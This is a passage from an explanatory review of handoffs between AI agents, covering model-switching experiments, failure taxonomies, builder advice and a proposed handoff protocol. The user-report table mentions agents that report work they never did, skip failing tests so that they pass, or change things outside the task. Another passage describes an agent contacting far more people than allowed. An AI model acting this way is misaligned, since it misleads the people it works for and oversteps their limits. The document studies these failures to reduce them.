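Giving a stronger model the full trajectory recovered less than half of its advantage over the weaker model. For the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have solved 79.2% of the tasks for $0.90 each, including the cost of Haiku's work, whereas the handoff solved 69.2% for $1.61 each. For the GPT pair, starting again would have cost $0.51 instead of $0.36 but solved 16 percentage points more of the tasks.

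Strong models did better with files alone than with the full trajectory, and weak models did worse. Success rose by about 3 points for the strong Claude model and 12 for the strong GPT model, and fell by about 5 and 6 for their weak counterparts. The confidence intervals for all four differences exclude zero. A strong model's trajectory apparently gives a weaker one guidance that it can't easily work out itself. With files alone, the weak models took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps after the switch as they did with a summary from the outgoing model.

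The timing of the switch also mattered. With the full trajectory, switching from Haiku to Opus early recovered 57% of Opus's advantage, and switching later recovered 39%. For the GPT pair, the figures were 44% and 30%. When Opus handed off to Haiku, Haiku retained 35% of Opus's advantage after an early switch and 61% after a later one, since Opus had done more of the work by then. Luna retained about 80% of Sol's advantage whether the switch came early or later.

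The prices may soon be out of date, and Ganz and colleagues switched models at fixed points, whereas a user would normally switch after seeing signs of trouble. The results also depend on the kind of work. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements one at a time, switching to the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of its advantage, because neither model could finish the task before the last requirement arrived. In difficult web searches, switching to the stronger GPT model recovered 96%, so the weak model's findings didn't hinder it, though starting again would still have cost less.

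### Whether changing the agent costs anything

Liu found that replacing an agent with another copy of the same model did not hurt performance. Ganz and colleagues instead replaced the agent with a model of different ability, and found that a strong model does much worse when it takes over than when it works alone.

The experiments also differed in what the new agent inherited. Liu's record contained the screens and actions but none of the earlier agent's reasoning, and every new agent began a fresh life. The strong models that took over a coding task inherited a weaker model's reasoning along with its half-finished edits. Results from runs that passed on only the files give a rough idea of which did more harm. Sol scored 16 points below its usual performance with Luna's full trajectory but only 4 points below with the files alone, so most of the harm seems to have come from the text. Opus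 scored 10 points below its usual performance with Haiku's full trajectory and 7 points below with the files alone, so the edits may have mattered more in that case.

*Handoff Debt* seems to conflict with *The Handoff Tax* as well, because the full trace gave the best results in one and often the worst in the other. The models' abilities explain part of this. Devstral solved fewer tasks than Qwen when both had only the code, and it gained the most from Qwen's trace, much as Haiku and Luna gained from stronger models' trajectories.

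How the earlier work was presented may explain some of the rest. KC and Budathoki labelled the trace as another agent's history and told the successor to check it against the code. In *The Handoff Tax*, the trajectory appeared as the receiving model's own conversation. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%, but the researchers didn't tell it to check that work.

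Neither coding study compared the original agent continuing its work with a fresh copy of the same model taking over at the same point with the complete record. That comparison would settle the matter for real software. The only direct measurement so far comes from Liu's worlds, and it suggests that a new copy of the same model loses nothing as long as it can read everything the old one saw.

### Whether structure helps

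Fixed headings made little difference in *Handoff Debt*. For all three successors, the success rate with structured notes was within about a point of the rate with a free-form summary. But in one task, only the structured notes led to a fix, because they named the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the earlier agent's partial repair. In another, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed, though it had succeeded with both the free-form summary and the full trace.

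*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit. GPT-4.1 read the history of an unfinished task and wrote either a structured list of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work, or a prose summary limited to the length of the list. GPT-5.4 then continued 739 invented tasks, such as finishing an order after the customer's address had changed.

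| What GPT-5.4 received | Requirements met, average per task | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| End of the transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured list | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |

The list outperformed the summary partly because the researchers cut some summaries short to fit, and because the list's writer knew which fields the final report needed for some tasks. On 429 tasks with neither problem, the list still scored 3 points higher.

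Liu's ledger probably failed where this list succeeded because its writers had read less. GPT-4.1 had the whole history and only had to sort the facts in it. The writers in Liu's chain had only one life and a short note, and often neither contained the rule they needed. Li and colleagues' scoring also favoured a list more than KC and Budathoki's did, because they checked for particular facts and actions, which headings help a writer to cover, while KC and Budathoki checked whether the software worked.

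The structured list's benefit also depended on which model read it. Five of the six models tested did better with the list than with the end of the transcript. The sixth, Kimi K2, gained 6 points on conversations but lost 9 on tasks with tools. When the researchers also required the agent to report the order's status correctly, the list's advantage in fully completed tasks disappeared for every model except GPT-5.4.

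Even when an entry is clear, the reader may not act on it. In one task, the list recorded that the address update was complete and that only a report remained. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and sent the report, but Qwen 3.5 Plus updated the address again and never sent one. Such repeats occurred in only two of the 114 runs where the list clearly showed the update as done. Repeating an address change does no harm, but a successor that repeated a finished step in batch B might send every customer a second notice.

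## Failures recorded in multi-agent systems and what builders conclude

When agents fail on a real job, the developer has a trace of what they did, but seldom a controlled experiment to consult. Researchers have labelled thousands of traces to find out what tends to go wrong, and companies that build agents have drawn conclusions from running their own.

### What a label can show

To label a trace, someone reads it and picks from a taxonomy, a list of defined failure types. Researchers usually build the list by reading a first batch of traces without fixed categories, then revise the definitions until several people apply them the same way. A language model can label a larger set once the researchers have checked its labels against people's.

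The resulting counts measure how often readers saw each type of failure, not how many jobs would have succeeded without it. Suppose the subagent in the batch B example writes to a legacy customer. One reader might label the trace "information withheld", because the brief omitted the restriction, while another might choose "no verification", because nobody checked the recipients before the notices went out. Both labels would be accurate. To learn whether a particular repair would have prevented the mistake, someone would have to rerun the job with only that repair.

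### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the first widely used taxonomy of this kind in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it from 150 traces, and their annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelled the other traces, and its agreement with people was slightly lower, at 0.77. The NeurIPS version of the paper covers more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

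Cemri and colleagues sort their 14 types of failure into system design (44% of failures), misalignment between agents (32%) and verification (24%). These categories don't separate missing information from poor use of information the agents had. The table regroups the same types by the cause each one suggests.

| What the label suggests | Types and their share of all failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
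| An agent lacked shared context | Did not ask for clarification 6.8%, lost the conversation history 2.8%, restarted the conversation 2.2%, withheld information 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Could be either | Did not know when to stop 12.4%, drifted off the task 7.4% | 19.8% |
| An agent did not follow what it had | Disobeyed the task 11.8%, ignored another agent's input 1.9%, disobeyed its role 1.5% | 15.2% |
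| Weak reasoning or checking | Repeated steps 15.7%, acted against its own reasoning 13.2%, checked wrongly 9.1%, checked too little 8.2%, stopped too early 6.2% | 52.4% |

Sorted this way, missing context accounts for between an eighth and a third of the failures, and weak reasoning or checking for about half. These causes can be hard to tell apart. An agent may repeat a step because it has lost the record of doing it, and an agent that disobeys the task may have received a garbled version of it.

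One trace shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor, and the supervisor never asked. The login kept failing. A reader could blame the phone agent for withholding what it had read, the supervisor for not asking, or the phone agent for using a username it had reason to think was wrong. Cemri and colleagues warn that the same symptom, missing information, can arise because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the software dropped it from the context.

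Most of these traces come from models of the GPT-4o generation, so the shares may have changed a good deal since. In several of the frameworks, the agents hold a running conversation, which gives them more shared context than a subagent gets from a one-line brief.

### Debates in which agents saw one another's answers

A larger and newer set of labels comes from debates. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of open models answer questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. In most tasks, each agent first answered alone, then read the others' answers and explanations and could revise its own for up to five rounds. The researchers labelled the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. One debate could receive several labels.

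| Category | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|
| Failed to recover from an error or use a correction | 94.9% |
| Agreed or decided badly | 83.4% |
| Poor coordination, such as a moderator choosing the wrong answer | 53.0% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 44.5% |
| Misunderstood the task or reasoned badly | 43.3% |
| Communicated badly | 14.2% |

Within the last category, only 29 debates (0.9%) were labeled as having poor information sharing, and in 98 (3.1%) the agents worked from different interpretations of the question. These counts are weak evidence about handoffs, because agents that read one another's explanations have little private context.

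The labels are fairly reliable. Three people labelled each of 200 debates, and on average their sets of broad categories overlapped by 82% and their sets of detailed types by 73%. The automatic labels scored 0.91 and 0.84 for agreement with the people's agreed labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

An error that has been reliably labeled may not be what caused the failure. Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Agents kept a wrong framing after a correction in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. This difference is partly circular, because a group that keeps a wrong answer to the end has failed by definition.

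The study also reran debates with a way for the agents to retrieve evidence, which can help reveal why they failed. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, this cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. About half the failures were therefore due to missing knowledge rather than a failed handoff, since no agent in the group had the evidence before. Among the debates that still failed, errors of agreement made up a larger share when the agents had tools, so someone who only counted labels might have concluded that the agents needed a better way to agree.

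### A simulated company with eleven agents

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which private context plays a much larger part. Eleven agents work in six departments of a simulated company, such as IT, human resources and engineering. Each agent has its own tools, logins and memory, and none can do another department's job. A task begins with one agent, which has to work out whom to involve and what to tell them. Of the 12 models tested on 300 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, completing 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 completed 42%.

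Some tasks failed because an agent passed on work without the content needed to do it. In one case, an agent asked the knowledge-base specialist to handle an article but did not send its text. The specialist rightly asked for it, but the first agent had already stopped and never replied. For the operational tasks, Yu and colleagues had checked that the user's instruction supplied every value the reference solution needed. When a downstream agent lacked one of those values, an agent further up the chain usually had it, so these failures come close to misreadings in the strict sense.

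In other cases the brief was clear but came at the wrong time. A developer agent asked a testing agent to change a file on a code branch that did not exist yet. The developer later created the branch but never repeated the request. Another developer agent created a checklist file and then asked a testing agent to create it. The attempt failed because the file already existed. Both testing agents needed an accurate account of the current state of the work, and more background would not have helped.

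Many failures were unrelated to sharing context. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to add a meeting to a calendar whose identifier was "alice-primary", but it used Alice's email address as the identifier. The tool returned a message that no such calendar existed. The agent went on to the next step and left the meeting out of its final summary.

Yu and colleagues consider delegation a central source of errors, partly because strong models often passed more than 80% of the checks on individual agents but completed far fewer whole tasks. Some of that gap would exist even if every handoff were perfect. If a task needs three agents and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, only 51% of tasks (0.8³) will succeed.

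The knowledge-base specialist, the weakest of the operational agents, provides better evidence. It did considerably better when it started a task than when it received work from other agents. The last stage of a job was also unusually difficult. In three-stage operational jobs, 77% of runs got the first stage right, 61% got the first two right and 25% got all three right. So 79% of the runs that got the first stage right also got the second right, but only 40% of those then got the third right. The third stage often combined emails, calendar entries and a final delegation, and Yu and colleagues did not count how many failures each of these caused.

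### What users report

People who delegate work to an agent see the results and sometimes its running commentary, but seldom everything in its context. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, they found 6,623 accounts of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected.

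| Group | Share of accounts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Ran on without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignored an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reported work it had not done |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Changed things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Stated a wrong answer with confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealed customers' names |
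| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skipped failing tests to make them pass |

Users usually can't see when missing context caused a failure, so none of the groups is called "missing context". An agent that ignores an instruction may have read and disregarded it or lost it in compaction, and the complaint would look the same. Mittal and colleagues also excluded failures of pure ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, so their figures can't show how common weak reasoning is. Only 42 accounts (0.6%) concerned how an agent delegated to subagents, and those were about needless subagents or excessive permissions.

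When checked against labels two people had agreed on, 95% of the labels the language model assigned were right, but it found only 66% of those it should have found. A larger problem is that people don't post about failures in proportion to how often they experience them. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how many had experienced a type and how often it appeared on Reddit. Of the 16 people asked about agents that flatter or apologise too much, 13 had encountered one, yet none of the 73 had mentioned this problem when asked to recall a failure. Users also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. Complaints therefore probably undercount omissions, such as a restriction that never reached the subagent.

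### How much is missing context?

Only the traces that Cemri and colleagues labelled support even a rough breakdown of causes. An eighth to a third of those failures point to missing context, and about half point to weak reasoning or checking. The debates can't change that estimate much, since the agents shared nearly everything. The share due to missing context is probably higher in systems that isolate their subagents, because the simulated company had failures that could hardly occur in a shared conversation, but nobody has counted them.

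Even at the top of that range, most failures would remain if every brief were perfect. A team that improves only its briefs will still have agents that repeat steps, ignore error messages and accept unfinished work. Better checking could catch some failures of both kinds, but a checker that hasn't been told about the restriction on legacy accounts can't check for it.

### Advice from Anthropic and Cognition

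Companies that sell agents have seen far more runs than any academic study covers, but they choose what to publish and seldom test one change at a time, so their advice is best read as a report of experience rather than as experimental evidence.

Short briefs in Anthropic's research system led subagents to duplicate one another's searches and leave gaps. In its 2025 account, Anthropic therefore advised that the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. For batch B, these would settle what finished work looks like and which records to clean. They would not necessarily cover the legacy accounts, because Anthropic wanted boundaries mainly to divide the work. An orchestrator could provide all four and still not say who must approve a notice.

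Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, is more cautious about using several agents. It recommends them when a job would clutter one agent's context, can run in parallel or needs specialists. It also advises dividing a job by the context each part needs. For example, the agent that writes a software feature should also write its tests, because it already knows how the feature works. Dividing work this way reduces the number of handoffs, and the advice from 2025 improves the ones that remain.

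Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, began from the opposite position. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, its co-founder Walden Yan (2025) set out two principles: agents should share context by passing on full traces instead of single messages, and actions carry implicit decisions. He imagined splitting up the job of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent, asked for a scrolling background with green pipes, builds something that looks like Super Mario. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine the two mismatched pieces.

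Giving both subagents the original request would help them build parts of the right game, but they could still choose clashing visual styles. Even a complete record of the past would not prevent this, because neither can see the choices the other is making at that moment. Yan's second principle therefore supports his recommendation that one agent do the work in sequence. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan that September, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone, where information disappears as people pass it along.

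Ten months after his first article, Yan partly changed his mind. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition now runs several kinds of multi-agent system, though Yan still sees little real use of agents that write in parallel. In the designs that work, several agents contribute ideas or criticism, but only one thread of work makes changes. One design uses an agent to review code. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe, according to ZenML's summary of the article, *Multi-Agent Systems in Production Code Generation and Review at Scale*. The reviewer starts with a clean context, according to gu-log, a blog that also summarises the article, so Cognition's best-known exception deliberately limits what the agents share. ZenML adds that training models to communicate and delegate well remains a problem.

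Anthropic and Cognition now disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic first succeeded with research, where subagents mostly read, while Cognition objected to agents writing code in parallel. Writing in parallel is riskier because agents that edit the same program on different assumptions can break it, while agents that read the same web page waste some effort.

### Passing on everything or writing a brief

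Builders still disagree about what a new agent should receive. One reason to pass on everything is that the writer can't easily predict what the reader will need. In the batch B example, the user mentioned the restriction once in an hour of work, and the orchestrator forgot to pass it on. A full history would have included it in the user's own words, along with the many small decisions behind "the same way" that nobody thought to write down. Liu's experiments also support passing on everything, since a fresh agent with the raw record did as well as the original.

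Researchers have also proved that a single agent that uses its context perfectly will do at least as well as a group that passes messages, if both are allowed the same amount of reasoning. The proof relies on the fact that a summary can't contain information about the past that was missing from the record it summarises. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, accept the proof but question the assumption of perfect context use, because a real model's accuracy may fall as its context grows.

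In one experiment, a small model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the same 100 arithmetic problems after varying amounts of unrelated text. An instruction at the very top told it to end with a line in a set format. Its arithmetic error rate hardly changed, going from 5.5% with almost no added text to 6% with about 63,000 tokens. But the share of responses without the required line rose from zero to 25.5%, or 51 responses, 47 of which had the right number. Similarly, an agent could receive a complete transcript that includes a restriction on legacy accounts and still fail to apply it. Stronger models would probably keep following the instruction through more added text.

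That is the main argument for a separate brief, which can put the few things that matter next to the task. A brief also costs less to process and can keep confidential material from an agent that isn't authorized to see it. Sometimes the history does harm, for example when a strong model inherits a weaker model's reasoning. A reviewer who has read the author's justification for each decision may be more inclined to accept the decision, which is a plausible reason for Cognition to give its reviewer a clean context.

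Whether to pass on the full record or a short brief therefore depends on the receiving agent's task. An agent that continues somebody's work gains the most from the record because it needs the earlier decisions, including those the writer would not think to mention. An agent that searches for one fact or gives a second opinion usually needs less, and may do better without the rest. In either case, a binding restriction belongs beside the task, because agents can overlook it in a long transcript or leave it out of a short brief.

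### A model of when splitting the work pays

Anchan and Sen quantify this trade-off for a task of L steps that succeeds only if every step does. The task statement takes up c₀ tokens and each step adds k more, so a single agent's context holds c₀ + kt tokens by step t. The alternative is a chain of agents, each starting with the task statement and a summary of s tokens.

Let ε(c) be the chance of failing a step with c tokens in the context. The model measures the cost of a step as

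g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)),

using natural logarithms, so that the costs of separate steps can simply be added. If the total is G, the chance of completing the task is e^(−G).

The attention tax at step t is the extra cost of carrying a long context, compared with a fresh agent doing one step:

a_t = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k).

The handoff tax, h, is what the summary costs because it leaves something out, after allowing for its shorter length. It is a different quantity from the one in *The Handoff Tax*, which concerned switches between models of different ability. If a new agent takes over after every step, there are L − 1 handoffs, and splitting pays when

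a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L > (L − 1)h.

If a longer context never reduced accuracy, the loss on the left would never be positive, and splitting the work would never be worthwhile. The theoretical argument for a single agent applies to this case.

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that reconciles a financial ledger one transaction at a time. They chose illustrative values: c₀ = 1,000 tokens, k = 400, s = 300, h = 0.02 and g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c. Each handoff then multiplies the chance of success by about 0.98. The attention tax works out at

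a_t = 0.002t − 0.0035,

which first exceeds 0.02 at step 12. Splitting does not pay overall until step 22, because the earlier handoffs cost more than they saved and the later ones have to make up the loss.

Handing off after every step is rarely the best way to split the work. Under these assumptions, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h/0.002) = √20, or 4.5. The table applies the same formulas to agents that do five steps each.

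| Steps in the task | One agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 30 | 32% | 41% | 59% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |

With five steps per agent, splitting the work is already slightly better at ten steps. Each agent should take more steps when handoffs do more damage, and fewer when accuracy falls more steeply. Similarly, the writer of a handoff summary should keep adding to it until the information another token would preserve is no longer worth the reader's attention.

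### Testing the model on ledgers

Anchan and Sen then ran the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions referred to an earlier one only by its number, so an agent needed either the history or a good note. As the single agent's context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, its failure rate per step rose from 2.7% to 71%. They used this curve and a separate measurement of the handoff tax to calculate that five-step agents should start to outperform the single agent at about ten transactions. They tested 100 ledgers at each of three longer lengths.

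| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, five-step agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The split system did better in every test, and on a related measure of success, the predictions came within nine percentage points of the results for both systems. At 100 transactions, the single agent also processed about 2 million input tokens per ledger, ten times as many as the split system. But the researchers ran no tests near the predicted crossover, whose uncertainty range runs from 6 to 27 transactions. Their estimate of the handoff tax is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

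The handoffs in this test were also unusually easy to write. Anchan and Sen told each agent to record the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. No transaction referred back more than twelve steps, so this format covered everything the next agent could need. An orchestrator with an ordinary job can't count on having such a complete format, and its handoff tax could be many times higher. The handoff tax in the model is also the same at every handoff, whereas in Liu's chains most of the loss came from summarising summaries.

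The model's single average tax suits small, scattered errors better than the omission in the batch B brief. If that brief leaves out the restriction and the batch contains a legacy account, the subagent will send a forbidden notice however short its context is. A developer can use the model to decide how many steps to give an agent, but should treat binding restrictions separately, since one missing sentence can outweigh the benefit of a shorter context.

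## A handoff protocol built from the evidence

Most repairs to a handoff, such as adding a missing sentence to a brief, take little effort, but the evidence for them varies. The table lists them in the order agents would carry them out. "Tested with agents" means that researchers changed that part of a message and measured the result, usually in a narrower setting than a brief to a subagent.

| Step | Evidence | Main cost |
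|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the user's request word for word | Inferred from errors in paraphrased requests | The length of the request |
| 2. Define every label the reader has not seen | Tested with agents writing to people | A 65-word instruction, or one extra call for a rewrite |
| 3. Separate known facts from assumptions | Inferred from errors in briefs | A few words per assumption |
| 4. State each binding restriction with all four fields | Tested with agents | Three or four sentences |
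| 5. Say what "finished" means | Tested with agents for the goal, inferred for the finishing test | One or two sentences |
| 6. Link the raw record | Tested with agents, with mixed results | Storage, plus tokens when the reader opens it |
| 7. Have the reader restate the task and ask about gaps | Restating in one's own words tested only with people; multiple-choice checks and questions tested with agents | At least one extra exchange, and a wait |
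| 8. Report results, failed attempts and open doubts | Tested with agents, with mixed results | A longer report |
| 9. Rewrite later summaries from the record | Tested with agents | Rereading the record each time |

Nobody has tested the nine steps together, so the protocol as a whole is a proposal.

### What the writer puts in the brief

The user's own words come first because a paraphrase can change the task, as when an orchestrator's paraphrase turned a new novel into a film. Copying the request doesn't remove any ambiguity in it, but it gives the subagent a chance to notice a conflict between the request and the brief. If the request contains confidential material that the subagent doesn't need, the orchestrator can copy only the relevant sentences.

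The orchestrator then adds what it has learned. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), a design for research agents, subagents with only a simple instruction tend to search aimlessly or recheck facts the main agent has already confirmed. The orchestrator should also mark its guesses. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* describes how a guess can end up being treated as a fact. The next agent needs a single query or action, so an agent writing a handoff with several possible explanations has to choose one, and it can pass that choice on without saying it was uncertain.

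A developer can handle labels by adapting the instruction that Jiang and colleagues tested, which describes what the reader has seen and directs the agent to define every other name. Their reader model ignored unfamiliar file names because the requester could open the files. A subagent may lack permission to open them, so the writer should check that the subagent can open every path in the brief.

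Restrictions need the most care. In one test in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), only 14 people in a firm's records were eligible for contact. When the researchers removed the limits from the agent's instructions, the same model with the same data contacted up to 220. Which limit the agent broke depended on how many extra people it could reach by doing so, not on the limit's legal importance. A writer therefore can't rely on an agent to follow a serious rule that its instructions leave out.

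Placing the restriction before the plan may help. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, handoffs that began with a plan or a deadline weakened 65% of restrictions, while matching handoffs that began with the restriction kept all of them. The restriction-first handoffs also received all four fields ready-made, so order may not explain the whole difference. Repeated summarising removed or weakened the name of the responsible authority in 89% of handoffs, the stop status in 86%, the prerequisite in 74% and the fallback in 54%. Fixed headings let software catch an empty field before the message is sent.

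The writer can define "finished" by describing the result and limiting the effort. In an example from UT Austin's course slides *Sequential subagents*, a subagent has to find out why a PDF is out of date. It must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, and it must stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes.

The link to the raw record is for questions the brief doesn't answer. In the study by Salle and colleagues, agents that only knew where to find their old history did no better, so the link should come with a reason to open it, such as "look here if two records disagree".

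### When fields help and when they don't

The four fields preserved restrictions very well, but Liu's structured ledger did not help agents pass on what they had learned about a hidden world. The results differed because the reviewer in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* had already identified the restriction in every run and only had to convey it, while Liu's agents had not yet worked out the rules they were meant to record.

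Liu also sorted the contents of the ordinary notes. On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, 16% of a late note consisted of true general rules, 18% of false claims, and 65% of events from a single game. On ten worlds without a loss, true general rules made up 44%. A better heading can't turn an event from one game into a general rule, because the writer needs other games to compare it with.

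A writer can usually tell the two cases apart by checking whether someone has already stated the information. The user said not to contact legacy accounts without approval, so the orchestrator can quote that in the fields. The next writer needs the logs to see the pattern of missing phone numbers, because nobody has stated it.

### Evidence on restatement

Doctors using I-PASS read handoffs back to each other. Clinicians use a similar method with patients, called teach-back, in which the patient explains the plan in their own words. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, lists three national organisations that recommend teach-back for informed consent.

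*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with agents. The researchers wanted to separate misunderstanding a task from doing it badly. For example, one model may take "prioritise urgent cases" to mean the sickest patients, while another takes it to mean those with the least time. The receiving model read a message and chose between the intended task, a similar task, and "none of these". The researchers repeated this six times for each message and model pair, changing the wording and shuffling the options. The model carried out the task in a separate call.

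Given the same messages, some models chose wrongly more often than others. A second model then rewrote the messages, guided by the features that predicted errors, such as whether the message stated the expected output. A separate check rejected any rewrite that changed the task. The guided rewrites cut wrong choices by 44% compared with the original messages, and by 40% compared with a general request to rewrite. Misreadings were rare to begin with, so the absolute gain was smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the gain came from a repair that helped every model, so a writer can use it without knowing which model will read the brief.

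This was a multiple-choice test, which is easier than restating a task unprompted. Yang and colleagues also warn that seeing the options may change how a model reads the message, and that its choice may not match what it does when it starts work. Nobody in the experiment corrected a misunderstanding before the model acted, so the value of a read-back between agents is still inferred from its use in hospitals, where it was part of a larger programme.

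The case for requiring a reply is stronger than the case for merely allowing questions. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), agents could ask for a missing requirement, but some made their final choice without asking. In one type of failure, an agent that had lost the rule for sorting objects picked a different box. Requiring a subagent to explain how it will sort the objects at least gives it a chance to notice that it doesn't know.

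The subagent should be able to read the files before it replies, as long as it changes nothing. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, agents found far more gaps when they could explore the data than when they could only read the task.

### What comes back, and what the next writer reads

A report should let the orchestrator judge a result without repeating the work. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent returns its findings, citations and remaining uncertainty. A verifier checks the report first and sends it back for more work if it fails. UT Austin adds a short, machine-readable receipt with the status, main claim, supporting evidence, commands the agent ran and open questions. An orchestrator can reject a receipt with no evidence before reading the full report.

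Failed attempts belong in the report because they are hard to reconstruct from files. KC and Budathoki interrupted 31 coding tasks after the first agent had seen a test fail and edited the code again. Qwen solved four more tasks with the best account of the earlier work than with the code alone, and Devstral solved six more. The samples are small, and telling subagents to report blocked web pages had mixed results, but a list of failures is short enough to include anyway.

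The report also has to mention any action whose outcome is unknown. *HGC* (2026), a proposal for moving work between AI providers, treats such an action as unfinished work that passes to the successor. If an agent released software and never got a response, its successor must find out what happened before making a conflicting release. A subagent that loses its connection while sending notices should report this, since a successor that assumes failure might send them all again.

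Later summaries should come from the record, which recovered most of the loss in Liu's chains for the two strongest models. This takes more reading. Suppose a job has eight stretches of equal length and the agent writes a summary after each. If it reads only the last summary and the latest stretch, it reads eight stretches in total. If it reads the full record every time, it reads

1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36,

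or four and a half times as much. For n stretches the ratio is (n + 1)/2, so the method gets expensive on long jobs. A team could limit it to the summaries that matter most, such as those that pass work to another agent. If nobody kept the record, Liu recommends a longer summary as the next best choice.

### Matching the steps to the stakes

A subagent that looks up one fact usually needs only the original request, clear labels and the expected answer, rather than all nine steps, because the orchestrator can discard a bad result and ask again. When the subagent edits files that someone can restore, the brief should also include the restrictions, the finishing test and a link to the record. The restatement is most useful before an action that nobody can undo, such as sending email, deleting data or paying a bill.

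A rough calculation shows when it pays. Let p be the chance that the subagent has misread the brief, d the chance that a restatement would expose the mistake, L the harm if it acts on the mistake, and q the burden of the extra exchange. The restatement is worthwhile when

p × d × L > q.

If the subagent misreads one brief in 20 and a restatement exposes half of those mistakes, requesting a restatement is worthwhile only when L is more than 40 times q. If someone can undo the mistake, L includes only the work of finding and undoing it. Researchers at UT Austin use nearly the same rule to decide whether to request a second agent's review.

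Extra information is worth getting only if it could change a decision. Yang and colleagues apply this to a sender deciding whether to learn more about its reader. Suppose the reader is equally likely to be model A or model B. One wording fails 2% of the time with A and 10% with B, while another fails 6% of the time with A and 4% with B. If the sender doesn't know which model it has, it should choose the second wording, which fails 5% of the time on average. If it knew, it could pick the better wording each time and fail 3% of the time on average. Knowing the model therefore lowers the failure rate by two percentage points. It would make no difference if the same wording were best for both models.

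Actions that can't be undone need a safeguard beyond the wording of the handoff. *HGC* ties each approval to one exact action, so an agent can't use it for a different one. If the user approved a notice to one legacy customer and the agent then changed the text, the agent would need a new approval. The mailing service itself should check that the approval matches the notice.

### The "batch B" brief, rewritten

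The original brief was "Finish batch B the same way and send the notices." Here is a version that follows the protocol, with the missing details invented:

> The user's request was: "Tidy up the customer records and ask people for their missing postcodes. Don't contact legacy accounts without my approval." Your part is batch B, the 212 customer records in imports/november.csv that were imported on 3 November without postcodes. I have finished batch A, so please leave it alone. Do not send a notice to any account marked "legacy" until the user's approval for that account appears in the mailing service. Only the user can give approval, and we have none so far, so save those notices as drafts. Merge records that share an email address by keeping the newest and copying into it any detail, such as a phone number, that only the older record has. If the names differ, leave both records as they are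 and save their notices as drafts. The user approved this way of merging for batch A. I am assuming it also suits batch B, but I have not checked. After merging, email the notice in notices/postcode.txt once to each remaining customer. You have finished when you have merged or listed every duplicate, the mailing service has confirmed delivery of every notice you sent, and the other notices are in drafts. If you find a case these rules don't cover, check my log of batch A in logs/batch_a.txt. Before you change or send anything, read through the records, then tell me in your own words what you will do, how many people you will write to, and what is unclear.

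This is more than 20 times as long as the original, but it would still fit on one page. It includes the sentence about assumptions because the orchestrator has tried the merging rule on only one batch.

After reading the records, the subagent replies that it will merge 17 pairs of duplicates and leave one pair unmerged because the names differ. It plans to email 154 customers and save drafts for 30 legacy accounts and for the mismatched pair. It then asks, "Nine other accounts have no type. Are any of them legacy? Unless I hear otherwise, I will hold their notices too."

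The orchestrator can check this reply because it contains numbers that were not in the brief. Merging 17 pairs leaves 195 of the 212 records, and 154 + 30 + 2 + 9 is also 195, so the subagent has accounted for everyone. The orchestrator finds nothing about untyped accounts in its own context. It therefore agrees that the subagent should hold the nine notices, and passes the question on to the user. The work continues in the meantime, and the subagent later sends this report:

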